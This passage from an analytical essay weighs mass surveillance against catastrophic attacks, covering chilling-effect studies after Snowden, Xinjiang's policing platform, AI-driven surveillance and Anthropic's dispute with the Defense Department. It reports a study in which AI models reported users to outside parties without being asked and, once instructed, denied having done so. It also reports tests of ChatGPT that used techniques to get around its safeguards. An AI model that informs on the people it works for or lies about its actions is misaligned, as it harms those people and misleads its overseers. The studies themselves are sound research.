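| New images | Recognises a type of picture | A few per cent at best, according to critics; developers claim far less | A photograph of a home laboratory |
| Grooming | Infers intent from a conversation | About 12 per cent in Microsoft's own figure | A conversation about making or using a weapon |

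Most attack planning belongs in the last row. An abuse image is illegal in itself, so a correct match gives the police most of the information they need, whereas asking how to grow bacteria is legal. Grooming detectors can also learn from many past cases, but detectors of catastrophic plots can't.

Existing tools for scanning text are crude. According to Abelson and colleagues, Europol, the EU's police agency, used a list of about 5,000 words in several languages, including slang for drugs and guns. They expect that if every phone reported people who used enough of these words, hunters, gun collectors and writers would be flagged. Speakers of minority languages might be wrongly flagged more often, because the software would have fewer examples of innocent text in their language to learn from.

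A government could compile a list of known manuals and propaganda, and China has done something similar. In 2019 journalists from the Guardian and other newspapers found that border guards in Xinjiang were installing an app on travellers' phones that checked the files on them against more than 70,000 digital fingerprints. Some of these came from terrorist publications, but others came from pictures of the Dalai Lama and a song by a Japanese metal band. Such a list also misses instructions that an AI model writes afresh for each user, because there is no earlier copy to list.

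Apple's threshold would not help much either. It works because 30 accidental matches on one phone are almost impossible. But a toxicologist's phone might contain hundreds of suspicious documents, all for the same innocent reason, and raising the threshold would do little to clear her. The threshold would also miss a plotter who had only one such document.

Scanning for abuse images can be worthwhile even if it misses many offenders, because catching any one of them may protect a child. There are many offenders, and some are careless. Scanning for catastrophic attacks can tolerate far fewer misses.

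An AI model that runs on the device raises the same problem. A scanner built into the program that runs the model could check what people ask it, but users could switch to a different program. A scanner built into the operating system would create the dangers that Abelson and colleagues describe.

A less intrusive option is for the model to refuse without reporting the user. Apple's Communication Safety works similarly. It blurs nude pictures sent to children and warns them, without giving Apple access to the pictures. A model that comes with a phone could likewise refuse dangerous biological questions, with almost no loss of privacy. This might stop a novice who uses whatever is on their phone. It would not stop someone who downloads an open-weight model and removes its safeguards, unless the manufacturer let devices run only approved models. The manufacturer, or a government that could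 put pressure on it, would then decide which software people may use.

AI has also weakened one of the arguments from 2021, when Abelson and colleagues thought that phones had too little computing power for much of this work and that software would struggle to judge intent in large amounts of text. Small language models now run on phones and interpret conversations far better than software that matches words against a list of 5,000. Scanning everyone for attack plans may therefore become more accurate. But the objections about who controls the scanner become more serious as it improves, because software that can recognise an attack plan in a private conversation can also recognise a plan for a strike or a protest.

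## How surveillance changes speech, search and research

Software that can recognise plans for a protest may change what people say even if officials never use it for that purpose. People who know that a system is scanning their messages may avoid subjects that could look suspicious. Lawyers and social scientists call it a chilling effect when people refrain from lawful speech, reading or research because they believe someone is watching. Almost everyone under mass surveillance is innocent, so innocent people bear almost all of this harm.

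The idea of a chilling effect comes from American law. Penney's *Chilling Effects* (2016) contrasts two accounts of it. In 1978 Frederick Schauer explained it mainly by legal uncertainty, since people who can't tell exactly what the law forbids will avoid even some things it allows. Daniel Solove later argued that people also censor themselves to avoid embarrassment or being labelled deviant, even when they expect no punishment. Clear laws would reduce the fear Schauer described but would do little for someone who doesn't want a stranger reading their questions.

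### Measuring what people did not do

A chilling effect consists of things people did not say or do, so researchers cannot count it directly. They can ask people whether surveillance has changed their behaviour, but people may not have noticed, or may not want to admit it. Solove pointed out that if courts accepted such claims without other evidence, anyone could establish a chilling effect by asserting one. The problem is worse under a repressive government, because people who are afraid to speak freely are probably also afraid to tell a researcher so.

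American courts have mostly been sceptical of claims that surveillance chills speech. In 1972 the Supreme Court held in *Laird v. Tatum* that a "subjective" chill could not replace evidence of a specific harm. In February 2013 it rejected a challenge to NSA surveillance partly for the same reason.

Four months later, Edward Snowden's disclosures gave researchers a way to study behaviour instead. On 6 June 2013 newspapers began publishing documents about PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained data from large internet companies. According to the NSA's own slides, Microsoft had participated since 2007 and Google since 2009. The programme was already running, so the studies measure the effect of finding out about surveillance. This is the relevant effect for a system like Bostrom's freedom tag, because everyone wearing one would know about it.

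### Wikipedia articles about terrorism

Penney started from a list of keywords that the US Department of Homeland Security used to monitor social media. He found English Wikipedia articles for 48 of the terms listed under terrorism, such as "dirty bomb" and "suicide attack", and added up their monthly views from January 2012 to August 2014. The total was more than 81 million. He then fitted this equation:

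views = a + b × month + c × after + d × months since June 2013

"After" is 0 before the disclosures and 1 from then on. Here b is the trend before the disclosures, c is any sudden jump or fall when they happened, and d is any change in the trend afterward.

The 48 articles immediately lost about 995,000 monthly views, a third of their total for May 2013. Two wars in Gaza distorted this result by raising views of the article on Hamas from about 72,000 in an ordinary month to over 900,000 in November 2012 and 1.2 million in July 2014. Without that article, the immediate fall was 24 per cent. The trend also reversed, from a gain of about 41,000 views a month to a loss of about 26,000.

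Traffic to English Wikipedia as a whole also fell that month, so the fall in traffic to the terrorism articles needs to be compared with that overall decline. For this comparison, Penney used the 30 terrorism articles that raters had found most sensitive. Their traffic fell by 26 per cent, or 25 per cent after he corrected for the correlation between one month's traffic and the next.

| Comparison group | Fall in June 2013 | Extra fall in terrorism articles |
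|---|---|---|
| All of English Wikipedia | 15% | 11 points |
| Articles on domestic security, such as government agencies | 19% | 7 points |
| The same articles, after the correction | 7% | 18 points |
| Articles on infrastructure, such as bridges and power lines | 2% | 24 points |

Views of the terrorism articles fell further in every comparison, which is good evidence that something affected them in particular. The size of the effect is much less certain. Penney emphasises that the fall in views of the security articles was not statistically significant, but this doesn't show that there was no fall, and he estimated each group separately.

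The Boston Marathon bombing on 15 April 2013, seven weeks before the first disclosures, is another possible explanation. It probably sent many people to articles about terrorism, and their loss of interest afterwards would look like a chilling effect. The surge would also make the earlier growth look steeper than it was. If that growth had continued, the 47 articles left after excluding the one on Hamas would have had about 3.5 million views in August 2014, whereas Penney's fitted trend gives about 1.9 million. A gap of nearly half seems too large to attribute to worry about the NSA alone.

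Penney acknowledges that he couldn't follow readers past August 2014, find a group unaffected by surveillance, or tell whether people read about the same subjects elsewhere. Later writers have been less careful. *The Most Important Laboratory for Social Scientific and Computing Research in History* (2026), a survey of research on Wikipedia, presents the chilling effect as established. *Wikipedia's Balancing Act* (2022) wrongly describes the fall in views as a fall in edits. It also cites a 2019 study by Xie, Johnson and Gomez suggesting that the effect was not consistent across languages. Non-Americans had at least as much reason to worry about the NSA, so an effect found only in English would be weaker evidence of fear and would better fit another explanation, such as the news from Boston.

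### Google searches in eleven countries

The other main study of the disclosures, *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior* (Marthews and Tucker, 2015), covers more subjects and countries. It tracked weekly Google searches for 282 terms during 2013 in the United States and its ten largest trading partners. The terms came from the Homeland Security list, a list of embarrassing but lawful topics that the researchers had commissioned, and Google's 50 top searches of the year. Nearly 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get a searcher into trouble with the US government, a close friend and others.

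Marthews and Tucker compared each term with its own usual popularity in each country, allowing for weekly swings that affected all terms. After 6 June, searches for terms that raters thought more likely than average to cause trouble with the government fell by about 2 points relative to the others, on a Google index that averaged 13. The researchers put this fall at roughly 10 per cent. The index fell by 3.3 points in the United States and 1.9 elsewhere. Searches for terms that might cause trouble with a friend fell only outside the United States.

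The result held when the analysis covered only the five weeks before and after the disclosures, and when it allowed for the amount of news coverage. The same test on June 2012, when nothing comparable had happened, showed no change, which makes a seasonal explanation unlikely.

The choice of neutral terms remains a weakness. They were Google's top searches of 2013, and some probably made the list because of events in the second half of the year. If so, searches for them rose after June because of those events, and the sensitive terms would seem to fall by comparison. The test on 2012 could not detect this, because the events had not yet happened. But this can't be the whole explanation, because the average popularity of the sensitive terms also fell when measured on its own.

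The estimate has also changed. Penney reports that Marthews and Tucker found a fall of 5 per cent. StatsChat's *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), a statistician's blog post about an early version of their study, says that searches of interest to the government fell slightly in the United States and not in other countries. It calls reports that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words "a wild exaggeration". A fall of 5 to 10 per cent is a reasonable summary, so most people carried on as before.

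Some of the missing searches may have moved to other search engines. Marthews and Tucker considered DuckDuckGo, which promises not to track its users, too small to matter because it still had only 0.4 per cent of Google's traffic at the end of 2013. But sensitive searches are a small part of all searches, so people who used DuckDuckGo only for those could account for part of the fall. They would still have found the information they wanted, though less conveniently.

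### Did it last?

*Privacy Behaviors After Snowden* used Microsoft's data on American web users, together with other sources, to track online behavior from May 2013 to January 2014, and found little lasting change. Use of Tor, a network that hides who is visiting which site, rose by at most 10 per cent, and only in the third to fifth weeks. Visits to web pages about privacy rose by 4 per cent in the first week and then fell below their earlier level, although newspapers kept covering the story. Searches for the British royal baby, born that July, rose far more than searches for anything connected with PRISM.

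This study shows that few people took the trouble to protect themselves or kept reading about privacy. It is often taken as evidence against a chilling effect, but it doesn't measure that effect. Someone who doesn't install Tor may still decide not to look up "dirty bomb", which takes no effort. The two results are consistent if people respond to surveillance mainly in ways that take no effort.

The study weakens the case for a long chill, because people who had stopped thinking about the NSA had little reason to keep avoiding subjects because of it. Penney's downward trend suggests a longer chill, but it is the part of his result that the Boston explanation affects most. Marthews and Tucker (2017), in *The impact of online surveillance on behavior*, argue that the research allows policymakers to move from asking whether surveillance chills behaviour to asking what to do about it. Their argument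 is fair for the first months after a disclosure, but the evidence on what happens after several years is inconclusive.

### People who change more than the average

An average fall of 10 per cent could mean that everyone searched slightly less or that one person in ten stopped completely. Surveys suggest that the effect is uneven. Pew Research Center (2015) found that 25 per cent of American adults who knew about the programmes said they had changed their use of technology "a great deal" or "somewhat", and 17 per cent said the same of their use of search engines. In a November 2013 survey by PEN, an American writers' organisation, 28 per cent of responding members said they had censored themselves (cited in Marthews and Tucker). O'Neal (2015), reviewing studies of surveillance after the September 11 attacks for the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, concludes that certain groups substantially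 changed how they worked and lived.

These figures are self-reported. Writers who were angry about the NSA were probably more likely to answer PEN's survey, and respondents can say they changed their behavior when they haven't. But surveys can capture what traffic data can't, such as an article that a journalist decided not to write. If the chilling effect falls mainly on writers and on minorities whom the police already watch closely, a small average effect can still mean a large loss to public debate, because other people depend on what those groups publish.

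### Whether some of the chill is useful

Very few of the lost views are likely to have come from would-be mass killers, which weakens the argument that some people should be afraid to look up dirty bombs. A one-tenth drop in views of Penney's 47 articles is about 290,000 views a month. If one reader in a million were a would-be mass killer, as in Bostrom's guess about the general population, probably none of those lost views would have been theirs. If such people were ten times as common among readers of these articles, they would account for about three. An encyclopaedia entry would also have told them very little that they could use.

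Deterring a question prevents more harm when the person wants practical help with an attack, because someone who gets an AI model to correct their laboratory technique gains much more than a reader of Wikipedia does. But the provider of a hosted model can refuse to give that help without making anyone afraid to ask about the history of anthrax.

### What people might not tell a chatbot

People often reveal more to a chatbot than to a search engine, because they explain their circumstances and answer follow-up questions. Providers also keep the conversations, scan them and sometimes pass them to the police. If news about the NSA reduced sensitive searches by 5 to 10 per cent, similar news about chatbots would probably have at least some effect. Researchers could test this by comparing how often people raised sensitive and neutral subjects before and after OpenAI disclosed in August 2025 that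 it might report users, much as Marthews and Tucker did with searches, but only OpenAI has the data. Researchers also couldn't tell how much of any fall came from people who had stopped asking altogether, because some would have moved to open-weight models on their own computers.

People would have benefited from saying some of what they held back. A user who is ashamed of violent thoughts might ask for help only if they trusted that nobody else would read the conversation. If they stay silent, the provider also loses a warning. The provider scans chats because dangerous people reveal things in them, but the more publicly it scans, the less they will reveal. After the shooting at Tumbler Ridge, companies came under pressure to report more users. A lower threshold for reporting may catch more of the people who still talk, but it may also lead others to stop talking.

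### Research that resembles an attack

People who study attacks have to do many of the things attackers do. A monitoring system could easily have mistaken Hong's laboratory trial, the retraining of Evo 2 on human viruses or Sentinel Bio's test order of Ebola DNA for the early stages of a plot.

A researcher at a large institution can usually explain suspicious-looking work with a letter from an employer. A graduate student or an independent researcher might decide that the project isn't worth risking a lost account or a visit from the police. Outsiders often test whether companies and governments are right about their own safeguards, so losing them would make the safeguards worse. In AI safety, people would most likely test models on harmless questions and learn less about what the models would do with dangerous ones. In biology, some scientists might switch to organisms that aren't on any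 screening list.

If monitoring prevented a third of the attacks that would otherwise succeed, it would reduce total harm unless slower defensive research made the remaining attacks at least one and a half times as deadly. Even a slightly later vaccine or test could do that, because an outbreak that doubles every week grows by half in about four days. However, epidemics rarely grow unchecked for long, and most biology has nothing to do with pandemic defence, so the actual loss would depend on which researchers gave up.

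Research is easier to study than reading, because grants and published papers leave records. One could compare papers per dollar before and after a rule, for the pathogens it covers and for similar ones it leaves out. Fear would not explain all of a drop, since some of it might come from the rule stopping dangerous work, as intended, and some would come from time spent on paperwork.

Schauer's account suggests that specific, published criteria would reduce the damage. A biologist who can consult a list of controlled sequences knows exactly what will attract attention, so she can work freely on everything else. She can't have that certainty under a system that searches for suspicious behaviour in general, particularly if its operators keep the criteria secret. Secrecy makes it harder for attackers to adapt, but it also makes innocent people avoid a wider range of subjects, because they have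 to guess what the system looks for.

### If the monitoring were universal and permanent

The people in these studies lived in democracies, learned about one kind of surveillance from the news, and could still talk in person or read books without leaving a record. Bostrom's Panopticon would differ in nearly every respect, so scaling up the figures from 2013 would not reliably predict its effects.

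A freedom tag would probably have a larger effect at first. Marthews and Tucker's 2017 chapter discusses the common claim that digital surveillance affects people less than physical surveillance. A driver may panic at the sight of a parked police car but hardly care about a distant database, because the car suggests that the police are interested in that particular driver. A freedom tag would be as visible as the police car and as universal as the database. East Germany, by contrast, relied on human informants and officers and kept files on only a little more than a third of its people.

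Visible mistakes would add to the fear. Penney notes that there was no evidence anyone had been punished for reading Wikipedia, yet some people seem to have avoided it anyway. In the earlier example of daily screening, the system wrongly flagged 3.6 per cent of innocent people in a year. If each flag led to a visit or a phone call and flags were spread evenly, more than 99 per cent of people with 150 acquaintances would know somebody who had been contacted. If a second check cleared 99 per cent of those flagged before anyone contacted them, only about 5 per cent would. The number of people who feel watched would therefore depend partly on how discreetly the system handled its errors. In practice flags would cluster, so nearly every toxicologist might know someone who had been questioned, while most accountants might not.

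Over decades, the chilling effect could weaken or strengthen. People may get used to monitoring, as the quickly fading interest in PRISM suggests. But if traffic returned to normal, that would not prove the chill had gone. People who grow up under surveillance may never think to ask certain questions, and traffic data would not show a drop in questions that were never asked. Researchers would also have no unmonitored group for comparison, a problem Penney already faced in a milder form.

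The losses measured so far are tiny compared with a pandemic that kills a billion people. Anyone convinced that such an attack was close, and that only monitoring everyone could prevent it, could reasonably accept them. They are a stronger objection to building the system before a specific danger appears, which Bostrom's timing argument recommends. The chilling effect would begin when people learned that the system existed, before there was any threat for it to prevent. Keeping the system switched off until then might reduce the effect, but only if people believed it was off.

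## Authoritarian capture and lock-in

A surveillance system that a government builds but leaves switched off is harmless only as long as nobody with access wants to use it against the public. A system presented as protection can end up being used for repression because its uses gradually expand (function creep), because a leader or agency seizes it and turns it on opponents, or because the government designed it for repression from the start.

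### Singapore and Peru

Function creep can happen without anyone deciding to widen a system's purpose, as it did in Singapore. In March 2020 the government released TraceTogether, an app that recorded which other users had been nearby, so that health officials could trace people exposed to COVID-19. Ministers promised that officials would use the data only for that purpose. In January 2021, when nearly 80 per cent of residents were using the app or a matching token, a minister disclosed in answer to a parliamentary question that the police could also demand the data for criminal investigations, and had already done so in a murder case. An older law on criminal procedure let the police demand almost any data, and the minister who had made the promise said he had not thought of it. Parliament then limited police use of the data to seven kinds of serious crime.

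Peru strengthened its National Intelligence Service to fight Shining Path, a Maoist group that killed tens of thousands of people. Vladimiro Montesinos, an adviser to President Alberto Fujimori, took control of the agency and used it to tap the phones of politicians and journalists. After a television channel reported the tapping in 1997, the government stripped the channel's Israeli-born owner of his Peruvian citizenship, and he lost control of the channel. Montesinos also bribed judges, members of Congress and the owners of most television channels, and he filmed many of the payments. *How to Subvert Democracy* (McMillan and Zoido, 2004) uses his records to show that he paid television owners far more than he paid politicians or judges. In September 2000, a small cable channel that he had not bribed broadcast one of the films, and Fujimori's government fell within about two months.

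A small police unit, not the expanded service, broke Shining Path. It found the group's leader in 1992 by watching a house in Lima and searching its rubbish.

### The policing platform in Xinjiang

Police in Xinjiang, China, have used the Integrated Joint Operations Platform since about 2016. The government introduced it during a campaign against terrorism that followed real attacks, including a 2014 market bombing in Ürümqi that killed dozens of people. Much of what outsiders know about the platform comes from *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019), a report by Human Rights Watch, which obtained the app that officers use and analysed its code with a security company.

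The platform combines data from cameras, some of which recognise faces, with records from checkpoints where people scan their identity cards and from devices that detect nearby phones. Officers add what they learn on home visits. The app prompts them for details such as a person's blood type, the colour of their car and how religious they are.

Human Rights Watch found that the app singled out 36 types of people for special attention. Some of the signs it looked for were mechanical, such as a phone that dropped off the network, a person driving someone else's car or a household that used too much electricity. Others were lawful habits, such as avoiding the neighbours, rarely using the front door or enthusiastically collecting money for a mosque. The app also listed 51 internet tools as suspicious, including WhatsApp and software for getting around censorship.

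When the platform flags someone, an officer questions them, may search their phone, and recommends what to do with them. In one week of June 2017, the platform flagged 24,412 people in southern Xinjiang, according to a police bulletin that the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published in 2019. The authorities sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", meaning internment camps, and jailed another 706, so they detained about two thirds of the people flagged. Another bulletin told police to investigate users of a file-sharing app one by one, and to intern anyone they could not clear.

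China says that the camps taught job skills and that Xinjiang has had no terrorist attack since the end of 2016. If the second claim is true, the platform may have prevented some attacks, although mass internment and a heavy police presence could also explain their absence. But the signs it flagged suggest that finding attackers was not its main purpose. Human Rights Watch later studied a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from one prefecture and concluded that the authorities had detained the vast majority for lawful, non-violent behaviour.

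### What changes when software does the watching

Until recently, a government needed many willing people to watch its population. In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, had about 91,000 full-time staff and more than 170,000 informants in a country of 16 million, about one watcher for every 60 people. Even Xinjiang's surveillance platform depended on people, and the researchers Adrian Zenz and James Leibold counted roughly 90,000 advertisements for security jobs in the region in a single year.

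Such large staffs are expensive, and some of their members may disobey. On 9 October 1989 about 70,000 people marched through Leipzig while thousands of armed police and soldiers stood ready, and the officials in charge let them pass. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) argues that people who seize power have always needed many others to cooperate, and that AI could remove this check.

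Language models already make it cheap to read what a whole population says and writes. If each of 300 million people speaks and writes 20,000 words a day, or about 27,000 tokens, a model charging 10 cents per million tokens could read all of it for about $300 million a year, not counting the cost of recording and transcription. The same money would pay 3,000 officials at $100,000 each, or one for every 100,000 people. Arrests would still require police officers, but far fewer people would need to know whom the state was watching or why.

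*AI Snitches Get Glitches* (Jeong, Pham et al., 2026) tested how readily models would inform on the people they work for. The researchers created 303 sets of fictional workplace documents that contained something reportable, ranging from dangerous products to an employee's job search or political activity, and 27 sets that did not. Each set had five files with the relevant facts, five routine files and a list of contacts. Ten models had access to the files and to email, and were asked only to summarise the documents.

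Six of the ten models reported somebody at least occasionally without being told to. Four did so in a small percentage of cases, GLM 5.1 in more than 35 per cent and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in more than 90 per cent. The researchers then spent less than $12 having another model rewrite the agents' standing instructions to encourage reporting. With the new instructions, nine of the ten reported between 75 and 97 per cent of cases.

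Most models made no reports about the 27 harmless sets, but this is weak evidence that they would rarely accuse innocent people, because the researchers had used the same sets to tune the instructions. Even if the sets had been new, zero reports in 27 cases would be compatible with a false-positive rate of about 10 per cent, a hundred times the rate in the earlier example of 300 plotters.

Jeong and colleagues also asked four of the models whether they had contacted anyone. All four admitted it every time until the researchers told them to answer evasively, after which they admitted it in fewer than 10 per cent of cases. Gemini 3.1 Pro sometimes acted more like a reluctant official, emailing government agencies about the employer's monitoring of staff in over a third of its runs on private matters. The tuned instructions made it send most reports on private matters to internal contacts instead,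 so an operator could probably remove this kind of resistance easily. Jeong and colleagues write that no real-world cases of such surveillance have surfaced yet.

Chatbots can also help people build surveillance systems. For *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, Hussain (2026) put 110 requests to the public version of ChatGPT between March and May 2026, on subjects such as city camera networks, profiling individuals and monitoring activists. Half were plain requests, and half used techniques for getting around safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 33 of the 55 plain requests and 73 of the 110 overall.

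These figures do not show how often ChatGPT helps with surveillance in general, because Hussain chose the requests to explore what ChatGPT might produce. One person scored the answers, although two AI models that scored them separately agreed in 84.5 to 95.5 per cent of cases. Hussain also did not test whether a web search would have helped as much. A government with China's resources would hardly need a chatbot's advice, but a poorer one might benefit from it.

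Companies that host AI models have some control over their use for surveillance. Hussain reports that in February 2025 OpenAI banned accounts it linked to China that had used ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring human rights demonstrations. Companies have a harder time refusing their own governments.

### Anthropic and the US Defense Department

US defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024. Anthropic's terms for the Defense Department, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), these limits were purely contractual, and Anthropic could neither enforce them technically nor directly see how the Department used the models. In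 autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept these two.

In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, Anthropic's chief executive explained the refusal (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values. He argued that the law had not kept up with the technology. The government can buy records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant, and AI can combine these scattered records into a detailed picture of anyone's life.

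The Department's spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, which he described as illegal, according to the radio station WFMD. The two sides may have meant different things by mass surveillance, since Amodei was worried about monitoring that current law allows. They also disagreed about who should set the limits. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised such concerns and would never have a veto over the Department. Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* that a company may criticise the government or decline its business, but that the military faces operational uncertainty if a supplier keeps control over lawful uses of a critical system.

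The Department also has a democratic argument on its side, since voters can remove a government but not a company's management. That argument is weaker when surveillance is secret, because voters can't hold a government to account for surveillance they don't know about.

On 24 February 2026 Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. He threatened either to designate it a "supply chain risk", which would shut it out of defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide the models. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, and on 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk under two laws.

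Courts have since reached opposite conclusions about the two designations. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process, and violated the first of the two laws. She accepted that the Department could choose any supplier it liked. But she found no sign that it genuinely feared sabotage, noting that it had continued to negotiate a contract immediately after acting against the company.

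On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., upheld the other designation by two votes to one. According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the majority considered it reasonable to fear that Claude might refuse to cooperate during a military operation. It held that this law, unlike the one in the California case, does not require the supplier to have hostile intent. The dissenting judge thought it does. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) reports that the majority attributed the designation to the failed contract talks, not to Anthropic's public statements, and notes that this conflicts with the California court's findings.

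On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that the ruling would let governments punish any company that fell out of favour, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raised no legal question of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. Until the full court acts, the designation stands, and the Department can order contractors to remove Anthropic's products from Department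 work.

Neither court decided whether the government may use AI to monitor Americans on a large scale. The case does show how far a provider can replace the reluctant official as a check on surveillance. Anthropic could refuse openly, which few Stasi officers could have done, and a judge protected its right to criticise the government. But Anthropic could not have detected a breach of its terms, and the Department could look for another supplier. According to Hussain, OpenAI's agreement with the Department also rules out mass domestic surveillance. However, an agency that runs an open-weight model on its own computers needs no such agreement.

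### Why a surveillance state might never end

In *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008), the economist Bryan Caplan observed that totalitarian regimes have mostly ended through defeat in war or because a new leader no longer believed in the system. Comparison with freer and richer countries contributed to that loss of faith. A regime could therefore last much longer if better surveillance helped it identify doubters before they gained power and a world government left no other countries to compare it with.

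Surveillance also helps governments suppress popular resistance. People rarely join a protest unless they expect others to join, so its first organisers have to find each other and spread the word. If software reads every message, the police can arrest the organisers before most potential supporters hear of them. East Germany is often cited as a counterexample, because its government collapsed within months despite having one of the most closely watched populations in history. But two outside factors contributed to the collapse, as Caplan's argument would predict. Hungary had opened its border to East Germans who wanted to leave, and Moscow did not send troops to save the regime.

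Caplan estimated a 5 per cent chance that a world totalitarian government will arise in the next thousand years and last at least a thousand more. He lowered this to 0.1 per cent if the number of independent countries did not fall, and raised it to 25 per cent if the world came under one government. These are guesses, but they show how much weight he placed on the existence of rival countries. Bostrom's scheme for preventing a Type-1 catastrophe would remove these rivals, since it works only if every country takes part. Worldwide coverage would improve protection but make abuse of the system much harder to end.

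Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that advanced AI could also keep a regime from changing course when its ruler dies. AI systems could store the regime's goals in many exact copies, correct any copy that changed, and pursue those goals for millions of years. This would require AI far more capable and reliable than today's, and people able to make it do what they wanted. Less extreme lock-in is already possible. North Korea's ruling family has passed down power twice, and the regime has lasted more than 75 years, partly by keeping out foreign news.

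A worldwide tyranny would be harder to remove because it would have no outside rival, but it could still break apart from within. The Soviet Union split along the borders of its own republics, and a global security service might split between its factions or regional branches.

### Building the system in calm or in panic

Bostrom's reply to the danger of "turnkey totalitarianism" is that a careful system built in calm might pre-empt a cruder one built in panic. Suppose, for illustration, that a careful system carries a 2 per cent risk of tyranny and one rushed out after an attack carries 10 per cent. If the chance of such a panic is *p*, waiting carries a risk of 10*p* per cent, so building the careful system now is safer if *p* is above 20 per cent. But a panicking government could also strip the safeguards from the careful system, leaving it as risky as the rushed one. If that happened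 in half of panics, the risk of building now would rise to 2 + 4*p* per cent, and building now would be safer only if *p* were above a third.

The history of American wiretapping suggests that the second version is closer to the truth. In 1978, Congress required intelligence agencies to get orders from a special court before tapping phones inside the country. Weeks after the September 11 attacks, President George W. Bush secretly authorised the NSA to bypass that court. Newspapers exposed the programme in 2005, and Congress legalised much of it in 2008. The careful system of 1978 did not prevent the panicked one of 2001, but it gave officials and journalists a clear rule that they could show the government had broken, and the programme came back under the court's supervision in 2007.

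People who build a surveillance system carefully also cannot choose who will inherit it. The Netherlands set up a thorough population register in the 1930s that recorded each person's religion, and the German occupiers later used it to find Jews. About three-quarters of Dutch Jews were murdered, compared with about a quarter in France. Historians count the register among several reasons for the difference.

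Bostrom's reply is therefore strongest for a government that expects a panic soon and can build something that is hard to repurpose. It is weaker for the High-tech Panopticon, because a network that records everyone all the time would be useful to almost any tyrant.

### Weighing catastrophe against tyranny

Surveillance is justified only if

fall in catastrophe risk × cost of catastrophe > rise in tyranny risk × cost of tyranny

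The rule uses "only if" because the chilling effect and the financial cost also count against surveillance. A worldwide system that lowered the risk of catastrophe by 2 percentage points and raised the risk of tyranny by 1 point would pass the test if the tyranny were less than twice as bad as the catastrophe.

To compare them, take a catastrophe at Bostrom's threshold, which kills 1.25 billion people. If each victim loses 40 years, the total loss is 50 billion years of life, so lowering the catastrophe's probability by 2 percentage points saves an expected 1 billion. Suppose the tyranny kills nobody but makes every year of life a fifth less valuable for 8.3 billion people. Each year of tyranny is then equivalent to losing 1.66 billion years of life.

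| How long the tyranny lasts | Its cost, in years of life | Expected cost of a 1-point rise | Does surveillance pass? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 17 billion | 0.17 billion | Yes, easily |
| 60 years | 100 billion | 1 billion | About even |
| 200 years | 330 billion | 3.3 billion | No |
| 1,000 years | 1,660 billion | 16.6 billion | No, by a wide margin |

Whether surveillance is justified therefore depends on whether lock-in is possible. The answer changes again if the catastrophe is human extinction, which would destroy the whole value of the future, while a permanent tyranny of this kind would destroy a fifth of it. The expected benefit of surveillance is then ten times its expected harm. The harm would be greater only if the tyranny were more than twice as bad as extinction, which would mean that life under it was worse than no life by a wider margin than ordinary life is better than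 none. People who agree on every probability can still disagree completely about surveillance if some are thinking of extinction and others of a disaster that humanity survives.

The result also depends on the assumed changes in risk, and both are hard to defend. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe from engineered pandemics in the next century at one in 30, or 3.3 per cent. A 2-point fall would prevent 60 per cent of that risk. Caplan's figures imply that a single world government raises the chance of lasting totalitarianism by 20 points over a thousand years, or about 2 points a century if spread evenly. If the rise is as large as the fall, surveillance passes only if tyranny is less bad than the catastrophe it prevents.

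Critics such as Tabarrok doubt that existential risk would fall at all, and think it might even rise. One reason to take this seriously is that governments built the most destructive weapons so far, and a world government could continue such work in secret with no rival to expose it. If a permanent surveillance dictatorship is itself an existential catastrophe, as Bostrom thinks, then the risk of one also counts as existential risk. In that case, a system that lowered the risk of extinction by 1 percentage point but raised the risk of permanent dictatorship by 2 would increase existential risk overall.

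## Privacy-preserving monitoring techniques

A monitoring system that caught attackers while revealing almost nothing about anyone else would be much less useful to a tyrant. Some cryptographers think engineers can build one, at least for certain searches. Segal, Feigenbaum and Ford (2016), in *Open, privacy-preserving protocols for lawful surveillance*, call the choice between privacy and effective policing a false dichotomy. They are largely right when investigators know exactly what they are looking for, but much less clearly so when the target is as vague as "someone planning an attack".

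### Structured transparency

An airport sniffer dog shows whether a bag contains explosives without revealing what else is in it. *Beyond Privacy Trade-offs with Structured Transparency* (Trask, Bluemke and colleagues, 2020) gives the dog as an example of structured transparency, which means designing an information system so that each party learns only the facts it is authorised to learn. The paper divides the problem into five parts and compares each to a feature of a letter. The last column of the table applies the parts to DNA orders.

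| Part | In a letter | When screening DNA orders |
|---|---|---|
| Input privacy | The envelope | The screening service checks an order without reading it |
| Output privacy | Leaving sensitive details out of the text | A result of "no match" reveals nothing about the customer's project |
| Input verification | The signature | The customer is who they claim to be |
| Output verification | The wax seal | An auditor can confirm that every order went through the agreed check |
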